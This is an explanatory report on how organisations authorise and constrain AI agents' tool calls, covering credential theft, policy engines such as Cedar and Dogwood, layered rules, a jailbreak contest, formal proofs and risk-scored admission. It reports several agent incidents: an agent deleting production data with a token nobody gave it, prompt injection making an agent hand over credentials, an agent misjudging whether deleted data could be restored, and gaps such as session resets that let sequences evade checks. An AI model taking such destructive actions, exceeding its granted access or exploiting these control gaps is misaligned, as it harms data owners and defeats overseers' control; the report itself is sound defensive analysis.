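The agent at PocketOS did its damage with a token that nobody had given it. NIST writes that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, documents and logs, and that even an agent with strictly limited rights may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. A careful policy for the agent's own identity does little if the agent can also read a credential with broader access.

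US guidance of 16 October from NIST and two security agencies advises organisations to build controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents, though it can apply to those that deploy them.

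In Silverlock's design, the program that runs the model's tool calls (the harness) holds the key that makes the token usable, and the model never receives it. A company can go further by keeping every real credential in a separate gateway that makes the calls itself.

AgentCore keeps credentials closer to the agent. Software on the agent's virtual machine can fetch temporary credentials for the agent's role from a metadata service, an internal address that supplies such information, according to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. SC Media reports that researchers at Zenity Labs found a single prompt could get an agent to request those credentials and hand them to an attacker. The service used an old version of the metadata protocol that didn't block this kind of request.

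A narrower role would have made the theft less serious. The default role gave access to other agents in the same account and region, so an attacker could use it to copy their source code and read users' conversations from their stored memory. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately criticised the role that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates automatically, because it also opened one agent's memory to others.

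Zenity reported its findings to AWS in December 2025. AWS had moved AgentCore to the newer metadata protocol by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September. They may have been harder to change because narrowing a default role can break agents that customers already run. Temporary credentials and a separate role didn't give those customers least privilege, because the setup tool had chosen permissions that were too broad. Anyone who deploys an agent from a starter kit should read the generated policy before connecting the agent to anything important.

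### What AWS and NIST had ready by December 2026

AWS has released a preview of verifiable identities for agents that share an AWS role, which until recently were hard to tell apart, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. AWS assigns each identity based on attestation by the service that runs the agent. Administrators can name the identity in access policies and find it in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. The preview covers agents on AgentCore and on Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes. It seems to be part of AWS IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent an identity, according to ITPro's report on Garman's December keynote.

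This allows different rules for two agents under one role, but somebody still has to write them. An agent that handles four kinds of task under one identity also still has more rights than each task needs.

A second preview, the IAM Credential Broker, handles secrets for systems outside AWS. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* (2026) dates it to 29 November and lists Salesforce, Snowflake, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud among the systems it can reach. For services that use OAuth, the broker stores the underlying credential and gives the agent's code only a short-lived token. When the agent acts for a user, it has only that user's rights.

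The broker removes the long-lived secret from the agent's files, which is an improvement. But the user approves access only once, and the broker then renews the tokens in the background so the agent can finish without asking again. The user's consent outlasts each short-lived token, so an organisation that wants access to end with the task needs another rule to end it. Limiting the agent to its user's rights also leaves the agent of an engineer with broad access able to do a great deal, unless the company restricts the agent separately.

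NIST is working on guidance, and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) took comments on the concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. In it, Booth and colleagues asked what makes authentication strong for an agent, whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, and how a person should delegate authority to it. They limited the project to agents inside an organisation and excluded those from untrusted sources.

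The paper received more than 600 responses. The NCCoE has released a summary of them and is still taking comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term US federal agencies must now use for AI). NIST's August blog post, which draws on the same comments, lists familiar bad practices: shared credentials, permanent keys, broad access, agents running under local user accounts, and too much reliance on human approval. According to the post, existing standards already provide fixes for much of this, including short-lived tokens that work only for a named service.

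In October NIST followed with ten principles for agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarizes them as treating each agent as an accountable identity with minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations, then a practice guide with working examples. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that one demonstration concerns building and releasing software. This is close to the work of an agent that changes production.

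### Whether least privilege is enough

A sceptic could argue that giving every agent the narrowest rights that let it work would prevent the disasters and make a further check on each action unnecessary. The record partly supports this. A token without access to production volumes would have stopped the call at PocketOS. AWS argues that least privilege matters at least as much for agents as for traditional systems, because agents act faster and at larger scale. Narrow rights also limit an agent in the same way whether it makes a mistake, is hijacked or is unlucky.

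The argument fails for rights that the task does need. Suppose a cleanup agent asks to delete a staging volume because the volume's owner reported in a ticket that the data is no longer needed. Now suppose the same agent asks to delete the same volume at the same hour because it is following an instruction in a planted comment, while the owner still needs the data. The caller, operation, resource and conditions are the same in both cases, and an IAM decision depends only on those inputs. A policy that permits the justified deletion therefore permits the other one too.

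Oswal and Cadeddu similarly argue that a network rule that lets an agent reach the payments system doesn't determine which payments the agent may make. IAM can be more precise because it can restrict operations and resources, but it can't use information it doesn't receive.

Under a stricter form of least privilege, the agent could receive permission to delete one specific volume within the next ten minutes, and only after the owner has confirmed the request, instead of permission to delete staging volumes in general. That would separate the two cases, but whoever issues the permission has to check that the owner really confirmed the request and that the volume is the right one. Least privilege has then become pre-execution authorization, with the judgement made when the permission is granted instead of when it is used.

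How much judgement remains depends on the task. An agent that compiles cost reports needs only read access, and limiting it to that removes nearly all its power to damage production. An agent that repairs outages may need to restart servers, change firewall rules and roll back releases, and it can't do its job without those rights.

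## Writing rules for individual actions

An agent that repairs outages needs permissions that could also cause one, so something has to control how it uses them. Policy engines do this by applying written rules to the details of a call, such as which volume it would delete or how many servers it would restart.

### A rule for deleting a volume

Cedar is an open-source language for such rules. AWS developed it and uses it in AgentCore Gateway to check agents' tool calls. A Cedar policy permits or forbids requests. It can refer to the caller (the principal), the operation (the action), the thing affected (the resource) and any other facts about the request (the context). The policy below lets a cleanup agent delete some storage volumes. Its field names are invented, since each organisation defines its own.

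```
permit (
  principal == Ops::Agent::"cleanup",
  action == Ops::Action::"DeleteVolume",
  resource
)
when {
  ["development", "staging"].contains(resource.environment) &&
  context.backup.finishedAt.offset(duration("24h")) >= context.now &&
  context.backup.account != resource.account &&
  context.ticket.status == "open" &&
  context.ticket.volume == resource.id
};
```

The volume must have a development or staging label, which excludes production volumes. Its latest backup must be no more than a day old and stored in a different account, so that one mistake is unlikely to destroy both copies. An open ticket must also name the volume.

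Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy matches it and no `forbid` policy does. AWS's IAM decides the same way. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision, and identical requests always get the same one. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so every evaluation terminates.

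The deletion call carries little more than the volume's identifier, so nearly all the facts in this policy must come from other systems:

| Fact the policy needs | Where an organisation usually keeps it |
|---|---|
| The volume's environment and account | The cloud provider's inventory |
| The time and location of the latest backup | The backup service |
| The ticket's status and the volume it names | The ticketing system |
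| The current time | A trusted clock |

If the facts are missing, Cedar cannot evaluate the policy's conditions, so it treats the policy as not matching and refuses every deletion. Somebody therefore has to write a program that takes the volume's identifier, queries the systems that hold these facts and passes the answers to Cedar with the call.

Missing facts are more dangerous in a prohibition, because Cedar also skips a `forbid` policy that it can't evaluate. A failed lookup can then let the deletion go ahead, as the forgotten label did in the IAM example. The policy above avoids this by putting its conditions in the `permit`.

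The agent should not supply these facts. In an AWS example of a rule about discounts, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. A rule can restrict the values that a model writes into a call, but it can't ensure that they are true. An agent that filled in the backup time could report a backup that didn't exist. The agent at Replit was wrong about whether its owner could restore the deleted data.

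Even when the facts it checks are accurate, a policy can allow an action that its author didn't intend. An open ticket for enlarging a volume would satisfy the policy for deleting it, because the policy only checks that the ticket is open and names the volume. The author could require a ticket for deletion, but only after thinking of this case.

The rule also has no effect on calls that bypass the engine. The agent at PocketOS sent its request straight to Railway with a token it had found, so a policy engine attached to its usual tools would not have checked the deletion. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a tool that prevents such bypasses on a server. The agent writes a script in a language that can't access the system directly. To read or write a file, the script must call a function that first checks a Cedar policy written by the service's owner. An agent with permission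 only to read logs can't delete them by writing a different script.

### Five gaps in existing engines

Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing policy engines are structurally unsuited to agents. According to the paper, they evaluate one request at a time, recognise only a single caller, cannot express that delegated authority must shrink, have no memory, and return only yes or no. Defenders can reply that users can add the missing history and context to the input, because these engines accept whatever data they are given.

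This reply works well for the single caller. If a user delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, a program can put all three identities into the context, and a rule can set conditions on each. AWS's discount rule already combines a fact about the user with arguments from the agent. The identity system must still establish the delegation chain so that no agent can forge it.

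To enforce shrinking authority, a program can work out which rights everyone in the delegation chain shares, and a rule can then check that the requested operation is among them. The decision is correct if the program is correct. Tallam wants a stronger guarantee, like that of macaroons. A macaroon is a credential that lets any holder add restrictions but lets nobody remove them. With such credentials, a bug in one service can't give an agent more authority than the person or agent that delegated to it has.

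Rules are harder to apply to a whole plan than to a single action. An agent could submit its intended steps for a rule to check for bad combinations, but an agent diagnosing an outage often can't choose its third step until it has the result of the second. Any list it submits at the start is partly a guess, and another component would have to make sure the agent kept to it.

Tallam describes policy engines as giving yes-or-no answers, which is true of Cedar but not of all policy engines. Open Policy Agent can return any structured data, and Kubernetes admission modules can change a request before letting it through. Tallam proposes six further outcomes: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's rights, modify the arguments, defer, and roll back. Software around a yes-or-no engine can provide some of these, for example by sending certain refusals to a person for approval. Others need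 a separate control. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that its engine can reject a note containing a Social Security number but cannot remove the number and accept the rest.

Tallam accepts much of the reply. The paper's recommended path keeps an existing policy language for judging single requests and wraps it in software that handles history, delegation and the extra outcomes. The remaining disagreement is over how much that software has to do, and the paper's evidence doesn't settle it. The prototype makes decisions in a few millionths of a second, but Tallam has not tested the full design with a live agent and argues for its correctness without a formal proof.

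### Permitted steps that add up to a loss

An engine's lack of memory matters most when the danger lies in a sequence of calls. Suppose the cleanup agent works under the volume rule and two others. It may correct volume labels, and it may delete backups whose original volume no longer exists. One night it takes three steps:

1. It mistakes a production volume for an old test disk and changes the label to "staging".
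2. It deletes the volume. The label now reads "staging", a six-hour-old backup exists in another account, and someone has an open ticket about the volume.
3. It deletes the backup, because the original volume no longer exists.

Every call satisfies its rule, but the company still loses both copies of its data. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives similar business examples. In one, an agent looks up a customer, invents a different account number and transfers money to it. In another, an agent approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds.

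AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, in August 2026 to deal with such sequences. A Dogwood rule can refer to earlier tool calls and their results. This one would have refused the deletion in the second step:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"delete_volume",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"edit_labels"::request{
      input.volume: context.input.volume
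    }
};
```

One Dogwood rule forbids an agent to delete a volume if there was a request to edit that volume's labels in the previous 24 hours. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood processes the history first and puts the result in a context field, which Cedar then reads like any other fact. Dogwood thus implements the approach the defenders proposed in their reply. Tallam had called that approach a "correctness and performance pathology", and AWS's experience gives the criticism some support.

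A rule that checks actions one at a time can fail when they overlap. Suppose a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 by adding up completed transfers, and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. All three pass because none has completed when the engine checks the others. If the rule adds up requests instead, the engine refuses the third. The two versions differ by one word, `response` or `request`, and both look correct to someone who imagines the calls arriving one after another.

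Dogwood also lacks some of Cedar's advantages. InfoQ reports that evaluation can take longer as the history grows, and that Cedar's tools for proving facts about a set of policies don't work on conditions that refer to the past. AWS made Dogwood a separate language for that reason.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine considers only events from the same session, going back at most 24 hours. The calling software chooses the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. If the cleanup agent relabelled the volume in one session and deleted it in the next, or if another agent deleted it in its own session, the rule above would not apply. An organisation can reduce this risk by having trusted software assign the sessions, but it can't write a Dogwood rule that counts actions across sessions.

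A history may also leave out some of what the agent does. Strands Box, an AWS sandbox for agents, keeps one record of shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic. A rule can therefore allow an agent to publish code only after the tests have passed, whichever tool ran the tests. But Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) notes that reads and writes to files that the user has directly given the agent access to don't reach the policy engine or its history. AWS also acknowledges that a bug in the sandbox's complex code could let an agent bypass the policy.

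### Microsoft's layered rules

Microsoft has used rules of this kind on live cloud networks for eight months, with more than 20 agents and over 60 playbooks. Under the system that Malik and colleagues describe, each call has to pass five layers of rules:

| Layer | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Platform | The caller must belong to an approved security group |
| Tool | The agent may use the service that maps the network but not the one that reaches devices |
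| Function | The agent may look up a device but not change its configuration |
| Parameter | The environment named in the call must not match a pattern for production |
| Execution context | The call must come during an active incident and affect at most 10 devices |

Any layer can refuse the call, and the engine reports the most specific reason. Most refusals came from the parameter layer, where the agent was using a permitted function with a value outside its limits. The paper concludes that controlling access to functions is not enough by itself, because without parameter limits an agent allowed to query devices could list the whole network.

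The team that runs each tool writes the rules for it in a shared repository, and colleagues review every change. Until the fourth month, the rules were managed centrally. After the switch, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. The people who know a tool best now write its rules, but the paper acknowledges that this assumes they know enough about security.

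Agents have no write access to the core platform or network devices, so repairs there go through playbooks. Configuration changes need temporary rights that last at most eight hours, and an agent can use those rights only through a playbook. The riskiest changes to production need approval from several people, and an agent can't start the approval process.

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized writes in the eight months. The system blocked all 47 attempts to gain extra privileges that it detected, and it refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Decisions took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% took at most 8.1 milliseconds.

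The zero is evidence only that the enforcement held. Where agents have no right to write, they should produce no unauthorized writes unless the enforcement breaks. They can write to telemetry and office systems, but a mistaken write that the rules allow would not count as unauthorized. The zero also doesn't measure how often an agent chose the wrong playbook or started the right one at a bad moment, which this arrangement still allows. The figure of 47 is similarly limited, because it includes only the attempts that the system detected.

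The paper is also inconsistent about scale. The abstract refers to thousands of operations a day by agents and playbooks together, while the results give 450 a day for all the agents. Playbooks would have to account for the rest, and the paper counts only 1,474 playbook runs in its measurement period. If that period was the full eight months, there were about six runs a day, and each would have needed hundreds of operations to bring the total into the thousands.

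The paper acknowledges that its parameter rules, which match patterns of text, can't express everything a team might mean. For example, its sample policy blocks changes to any environment that matches `prod-.*`, which covers "prod-east" but leaves an environment named "production" unprotected.

Even so, the division of labour is a sensible way to manage risk. The agent can still diagnose a fault, and the repair is left to tested steps. But an agent can't repair a fault that nobody has written a playbook for. An organisation that wants agents to handle new kinds of outage would have to let them write to production, and Microsoft's results provide little evidence of how safely rules alone would control those writes.

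### A fixed check against persuasive attackers

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) tests whether people who can persuade a model to take a forbidden action can also get that action past a policy engine. The paper presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking every tool call before it runs. A passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as a maximum payment.

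The program that runs the agent pauses each call and sends it to the engine for a decision. The engine first checks that the passport is active and includes the requested capability. It then finds the rules for that kind of action and refuses the call if there are none, or if the agent's identity hasn't been verified to the level they require. Finally, it compares the call's arguments with the passport's limits. No language model takes part in the decision, and the engine signs a record of each decision. The specification also lets the engine send a call to a person for approval, but the reference software doesn't yet support this.

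Uchibeke's company, APort, tested the design in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make transfers it should have refused. The easiest of the five levels had a permissive policy with high limits, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

At the easiest level, the model refused to request a transfer in 202 attempts. The other 586 reached the engine, which allowed all but five. The 74.6% therefore measures how often people persuaded the model to request a transfer when the rules blocked almost nothing, and is a good reason not to rely on the model alone.

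The zero at the hardest level shows much less about the rules, because the agent's passport there gave it no capabilities and a spending limit of $0. A working engine would refuse every transfer with those settings, including any that a real customer needs. The contest does show that participants who persuaded the model still couldn't get a transfer past the engine, but not how a policy that allowed useful work would handle a request for a harmful transfer within its limits. The three levels in between might have been more informative, but the paper's comparison leaves them out.

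Uchibeke acknowledges other weaknesses. Participants chose their own levels, the contest covered only banking, and people who enter such contests may attack differently from professional criminals. The design also depends on the software around the agent to send every call for a decision. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the product, so an independent test would carry more weight.

The engine also evaluates each call separately, so many small transfers could add up to a forbidden total. The sample passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, but rules in the current version can't read a stored total, so another program would have to track the total and supply it. A draft of the next version adds this kind of running count.

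Both designs are probably fast enough. The passport check took a median of 53 milliseconds on APort's cloud service, excluding network time. That is far slower than Microsoft's 3.2 milliseconds, but short compared with most operations an agent performs.

### What a mathematical proof adds

Greenlight, which AWS announced at its December 2026 conference and offers as a preview, is meant to help organisations write and check rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes the process. A language model drafts rules from material the customer selects, such as written procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts between the rules and for ways the agent could exceed its approved access. Before accepting a change, the customer can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.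 AgentCore Gateway or Strands Box enforces the approved rules outside the agent, so the agent can't alter them.

**Automated reasoning** uses mathematical logic to establish whether a statement follows from a set of rules and assumptions. To check the volume rule, a program can translate all the company's policies into a formula, add the condition that the volume has a production label, and search for a request that satisfies the whole formula. Any such request is a counterexample that shows an engineer how the policies could fail to protect a production volume. If the program proves that no such request exists, the result covers every possible request, including combinations that no tester would have tried.

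Automated analysis is useful because people easily misread rules. AWS gives the example of a policy that allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so the policy now allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items that it would previously have refused, even though the extra condition seems to make the policy stricter. Cedar's analysis tool detects that the new version is more permissive. It can also find a rule that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in two tiers at once.

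ITWeb quotes Garman, the AWS chief executive, as saying of Greenlight that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about breaking rules is reasonable if the model of the system is accurate and every action passes through the enforcement point. But "no chance of misinterpretation" is too strong, because a language model translates the customer's documents into rules before any proof begins.

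AWS's guidance on drafting Dogwood rules shows how translating a sentence into a rule can go wrong. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by each caller or three from each account, and both readings produce valid rules. Validation doesn't confirm that a rule matches what its author meant, so AWS tells customers to compare every generated rule with the original sentence.

In an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends, Shawn Bice of AWS was more careful than Garman, saying that a proof holds only for the policies and system that the organisation has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. He declined to give a general estimate of the time and money it takes to turn company policies into rules for agents. Legal, financial and other teams have their own requirements, which may conflict. Greenlight can help find the conflicts, but people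 have to resolve them.

It is less clear how Greenlight handles rules about sequences. Computertrends reports that Greenlight examines combinations of possible tool calls, but Cedar's existing analysis can't handle Dogwood's conditions about the past. AWS may have developed another method for these conditions, but neither Computertrends nor Help Net Security describes one.

A proof about the volume rule would show that the engine never permits the deletion of a volume whose recorded label is "production". If someone had mislabeled a production volume, the proof would still be valid, but the data could be deleted. The proof also wouldn't show that a day-old backup is recent enough. It probably is for a test disk, but a database that takes orders every minute could lose a day's sales.

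Some requirements can't be translated directly into rules. AWS gives the example of telling agents to act in a customer's best financial interest, which sets no condition on any particular action. "Don't delete data that someone still needs" has the same problem. A policy author can substitute conditions that an engine can check, such as a recent backup and an open ticket, and a proof can show that the policies enforce them. But meeting those conditions doesn't establish that nobody needs the data, so somebody still has to find that out before the deletion.

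## Deciding whether a proposed change is justified now

The need for the data on a storage volume can change overnight, so a rule written last month can't establish whether anyone still needs it. Context-aware admission is a form of pre-execution authorization that bases each decision on current facts. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary, by He and Yu, is one of the fullest published designs of this kind.

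### From a proposal to an execution contract

In this design the agent has no credentials for production and can only submit a proposal. Software rewrites the proposal as an **execution contract**, a fixed form that states the target, the parameters, the conditions that must hold before and after the change, and how to undo it.

He and Yu follow one proposal through the system. An operations agent notices slow responses and wants to route traffic around a blocked entry point to the network. It proposes a firewall rule that lets traffic reach a group of servers on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The contract might look like this:

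```
operation:     add inbound firewall rule
target:        security group sg-01
port:          443
source:        198.51.100.0/24
precondition:  no rule for port 443 exists
rollback:      delete the rule
```

The operation, target, port and rollback come from He and Yu's example, and the other two lines are illustrative. Much of the risk depends on the source line, which admits 256 addresses as written but would admit the whole internet if it were 0.0.0.0/0.

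UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* show why the fixed form helps. They contrast the goal "fix grades and notify everyone" with a request that names one course, one quiz, one student, the opening and closing times, and a fingerprint of the questions. An agent that receives only the goal works out the targets and recipients while it runs, so whoever approved the goal can't have considered them.

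A contract can still misdescribe a change. In the Opus 5 incident, a contract that recorded only a schema comparison would have omitted the reset of the live database. The software that writes contracts must therefore account for what each tool changes as a side effect. The rollback line can also mislead. Deleting the firewall rule closes the port, but it doesn't recover anything an intruder copied while the port was open.

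### Attaching evidence to the contract

A second component gathers the evidence for the decision. For the firewall rule, this includes measurements of the slow responses, the current settings of the security group, and incident ticket INC-101. If the ticket is missing or the measurements are too old, the proposal fails at this stage.

The system then computes a **hash** of the evidence, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. Each approver signs the contract and this hash together. An approval for port 443 therefore doesn't cover port 22, and one based on Monday's measurements doesn't cover the same rule on Thursday.

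The hash shows that the evidence is what the approvers signed for, but it can't show that the evidence was true or that it supported the change. Slow responses and an open ticket establish that something is wrong, but not that a new firewall rule would fix it, because a failing database could produce the same measurements and ticket.

### How a score sets the level of checking

Not every change deserves the same scrutiny, so the system next estimates how much harm the action could do. He and Yu define this consequence score as

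*R* = α*B* + β*P* + γ*D* + δ*I* + η*U*

where the five terms are:

- *B*, blast radius: the resources, services and network zones the action affects
- *P*, privilege expansion: the extra access the action requires
- *D*, data sensitivity: the risk of exposing personal or regulated data
- *I*, irreversibility: the cost and difficulty of undoing the action
- *U*, uncertainty: gaps in the measurements or low confidence in the evidence

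The Greek letters are weights. Security engineers set them by replaying past incidents and comparing the classifications with expert consensus. The engineers favor stricter checks when uncertainty is high.

The score, the organisation's policy and any legal constraints together determine one of six levels:

| Level | Example | What the system requires |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Diagnostic query | The agent may only read |
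| L1 | Restarting servers in batches | The agent drafts the change and a person submits it |
| L2 | Restarting a service that stores no data | A policy engine allows it |
| L3 | Adding servers automatically, or returning to an earlier release | A validator panel approves it |
| L4 | Changing a firewall rule or exporting logs | A validator panel and human operators approve it |
| L5 | Deleting audit logs | Agents may never do this |

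A validator panel is a group of models or programs that judge the same proposal independently and vote. Level L1 needs a person for every change while L2 needs nobody, so an organisation that copies the scheme can't assume that a higher level means a stricter or safer check.

The firewall rule scores 8.5, which puts it at L4, so it goes to the panel and then to human operators. If they approve, the system issues a **grant**, a signed, short-lived permission for this one change, which He and Yu call a certificate. The grant contains the contract, the hash of the evidence, the score, the level and the approvals. It also states which identity will carry out the change, when the grant is valid and which policy version applied. A separate gateway holds the real credentials and makes its own checks before executing anything.

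If the agent had asked to give the whole internet access to port 22, which administrators use for remote login, the panel's security validator would have vetoed the proposal and the system would not have issued a grant.

Four conditions must all hold before the system issues a grant:

1. Policy permits this kind of action on this target.
2. The required evidence exists, is fresh and comes from a trusted source.
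3. The reviews required at this level are complete.
4. The executing identity, the validity period and the revocation status are in order.

Only the third condition lets someone judge whether the change makes sense. At L2 the required review is a policy check, so a restart goes ahead if it breaks no rule and the required evidence is present. For low-scoring actions, the system can therefore check whether live evidence justifies a change only to the extent that someone has written the justification as a rule. This may be a sensible way to save effort, but it makes accurate scoring very important, because an action scored too low skips that judgement altogether.

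### A single danger can disappear in the sum

He and Yu publish no weights, scale or thresholds, so any numerical test of the formula needs assumptions. Suppose that each term runs from 0 to 10 and each weight is 0.2. An agent proposes to delete the only copy of a small database. The deletion is completely irreversible and scores 10 on that term, but it affects one system, needs no new access, exposes nothing and involves little uncertainty, so it scores 1 on each of the others:

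*R* = 0.2 × (10 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.8

A routine change that scores 3 on every term gets an overall score of 3.0, so the formula ranks it as more dangerous than the permanent loss of a database.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the weights add up to 1, an action that scores 10 on one term and 1 on the rest gets 1 + 9*w*, where *w* is the weight of the dangerous term. To raise the deletion's score to 7, engineers would have to give irreversibility a weight of two thirds. If the other four terms shared the remainder equally, an action whose only danger was exposing personal data would get 1.75. Whatever the weights, the scores of five such actions, each dangerous on a different term, average 2.8.

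The published example doesn't fit equal weights either. A firewall rule is easy to delete, so its irreversibility should be low. With a 1 on that term and 10 on all the others, the rule would score only 8.2, below the 8.5 that He and Yu give it. They must have used unequal weights or a different scale, or chosen the number to illustrate a high score.

An organisation can add a floor, a minimum level of checking that applies whenever one term is high. For example, any action with an irreversibility of 8 or more could require human approval regardless of its total. Another version uses the larger of *R* and the highest single term, which would raise the deletion from 2.8 to 10. Floors send more changes to people for review, because one overestimated term can trigger a floor. He and Yu's design allows floors, since policy can set requirements for a class of action that a low score can't override.

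UT Austin sorts actions into five tiers by consequences and reversibility instead of adding up a score. Deleting data falls in the top tier, which requires two people or a special emergency procedure. The tiers are cruder than a score, but they keep a small blast radius from offsetting an irreversible loss.

A veto alone can't block an action that scores too low to reach the validator panel. The security validator that would veto the port 22 rule is part of that panel, and an action that scores 2.8 may never get there.

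A system can prohibit classes of action without scoring them. He and Yu place deleting audit logs in the top level, and elsewhere give deleting databases as an example of what an agent might be barred from doing. A ban is the most dependable of these remedies when the agent doesn't need the action. A company that uses an agent to clean up storage can't ban deletion, but it could ban deleting any volume that has no second copy. A ban also depends on an accurate contract, because the system can't refuse a deletion it has recorded as something else.

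Two weaknesses remain even with floors. The formula scores each contract separately, so an agent that deletes forty volumes through forty proposals can get a low blast radius score on each one. The formula also treats uncertainty as just another term in the sum, so with equal weights it adds at most 2 points. But if the system has no information about what depends on a volume, it can't estimate the blast radius of deleting it either, so high uncertainty should probably have its own floor.

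### Results from one workstation

He and Yu built a prototype and tested it on 500 execution contracts: 200 for cloud infrastructure, 150 for releasing software and 150 for handling data. Three engineers independently labelled each contract with the decision, the level of review and the safety outcome they expected, and settled disagreements by discussion and majority vote. The researchers then ran the full set five times, for 2,500 attempts in total.

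| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the engineers on the level of review | 96.8% |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Median time to admit by rules alone | 1.84 ms |
| Median time to admit with a validator panel | 185 ms |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with asking a person every time | 68.2% |

Everything ran on one workstation. The evidence came from recorded or synthetic data, and software adapters simulated the systems that the agent would have changed. The times therefore exclude querying real monitoring and ticketing systems, which could easily take longer than the admission itself. Still, the system's own calculations needn't slow an agent down much, since even the panel made about 95% of its decisions within 380 ms.

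The safety figures are harder to interpret. If the 0.4% refers to all 2,500 attempts, it means ten unsafe admissions. Because each contract was run five times, the system could have wrongly admitted the same two contracts on every run. He and Yu don't report how many of the 500 contracts were unsafe. If 50 were, admitting two would mean the system let through 4% of the unsafe contracts.

The routing figure means that about 16 contracts in 500 were sent to the wrong level. It doesn't separate harmless restarts sent to a person, which waste a few minutes, from dangerous deletions sent to a rule-only check, which could lose data. He and Yu don't say whether they tuned the weights on separate examples. If they used the same contracts, the agreement would look better than it would on new ones.

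The paper lists seven simpler arrangements for comparison, including static permissions and human approval of everything, but gives no results for them. So it can't show how many unsafe changes its more complex system caught that a good set of rules would have missed. With the reduction in approvals, an organisation with 1,000 proposals a day and the same mix of changes would still send about 318 of them to people for approval.

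### Other definitions of context

Fatmi's Faramesh defines context more narrowly. Its decisions depend only on the action, the policy and the recorded state of the system, such as budgets, rate counters and approvals. Before each decision, the software converts the request into a standard form and discards the agent's explanation for it.

The conversion matters because agents describe the same action in many ways. "Deploy the payments service to production", a tool call that names the environment `prod`, and another that uses the word "release" all become one record with one hash. This would have helped with Microsoft's sample rule, which missed an environment named "production". In Fatmi's test, 10,000 requests with the same meaning all produced the same hash. But Fatmi's own software generated the variations, so the test doesn't show how well the conversion handles wording nobody anticipated.

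Faramesh returns "permit", "deny" or "defer". A deferred action waits, usually for a person's approval. That approval becomes part of the recorded state rather than releasing the action directly, and Faramesh evaluates the action again. It can still deny the action if the budget has run out in the meantime.

Discarding the agent's explanation prevents a persuasive but false reason from affecting the decision, but it also removes a true reason unless another system has recorded it. If the recorded state includes an owner's confirmation that a volume is disposable, Faramesh can permit the deletion and refuse an otherwise identical one that lacks confirmation. If the confirmation appears only in the agent's explanation, Faramesh cannot distinguish the two requests. Fatmi's approach is therefore closer to He and Yu's than it first appears, because both can use any fact that a trusted system records.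 Only He and Yu add a panel to judge what the facts mean.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, includes the agent itself in the context. The design considers which model and tools the agent uses, how it has behaved recently, what condition its surroundings are in, and what earlier tests showed about it. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it passes two tests:

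*eligible*(*e*, *t*) = *valid*(*e*, *t*) **and** *applicable*(*e*, *Xₜ*)

Here *Xₜ* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if present conditions match those in which it was collected. Shajari's example is a trading agent that did well in calm markets. After a market crash, the test report is still genuine but is now weak evidence of how the agent will trade. Similarly, a test in which an agent rolled back software safely may stop applying when the vendor updates the model, even if the agent keeps its name and credentials.

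The system uses the eligible evidence to determine how much authority the agent should have, up to a ceiling its owner has set. Whenever that authority changes, a counter called the **epoch** advances. In one example, an agent gets approval for an order during epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and epoch 42 begins. The old approval is no longer valid, even though nobody has edited a policy or cancelled the order.

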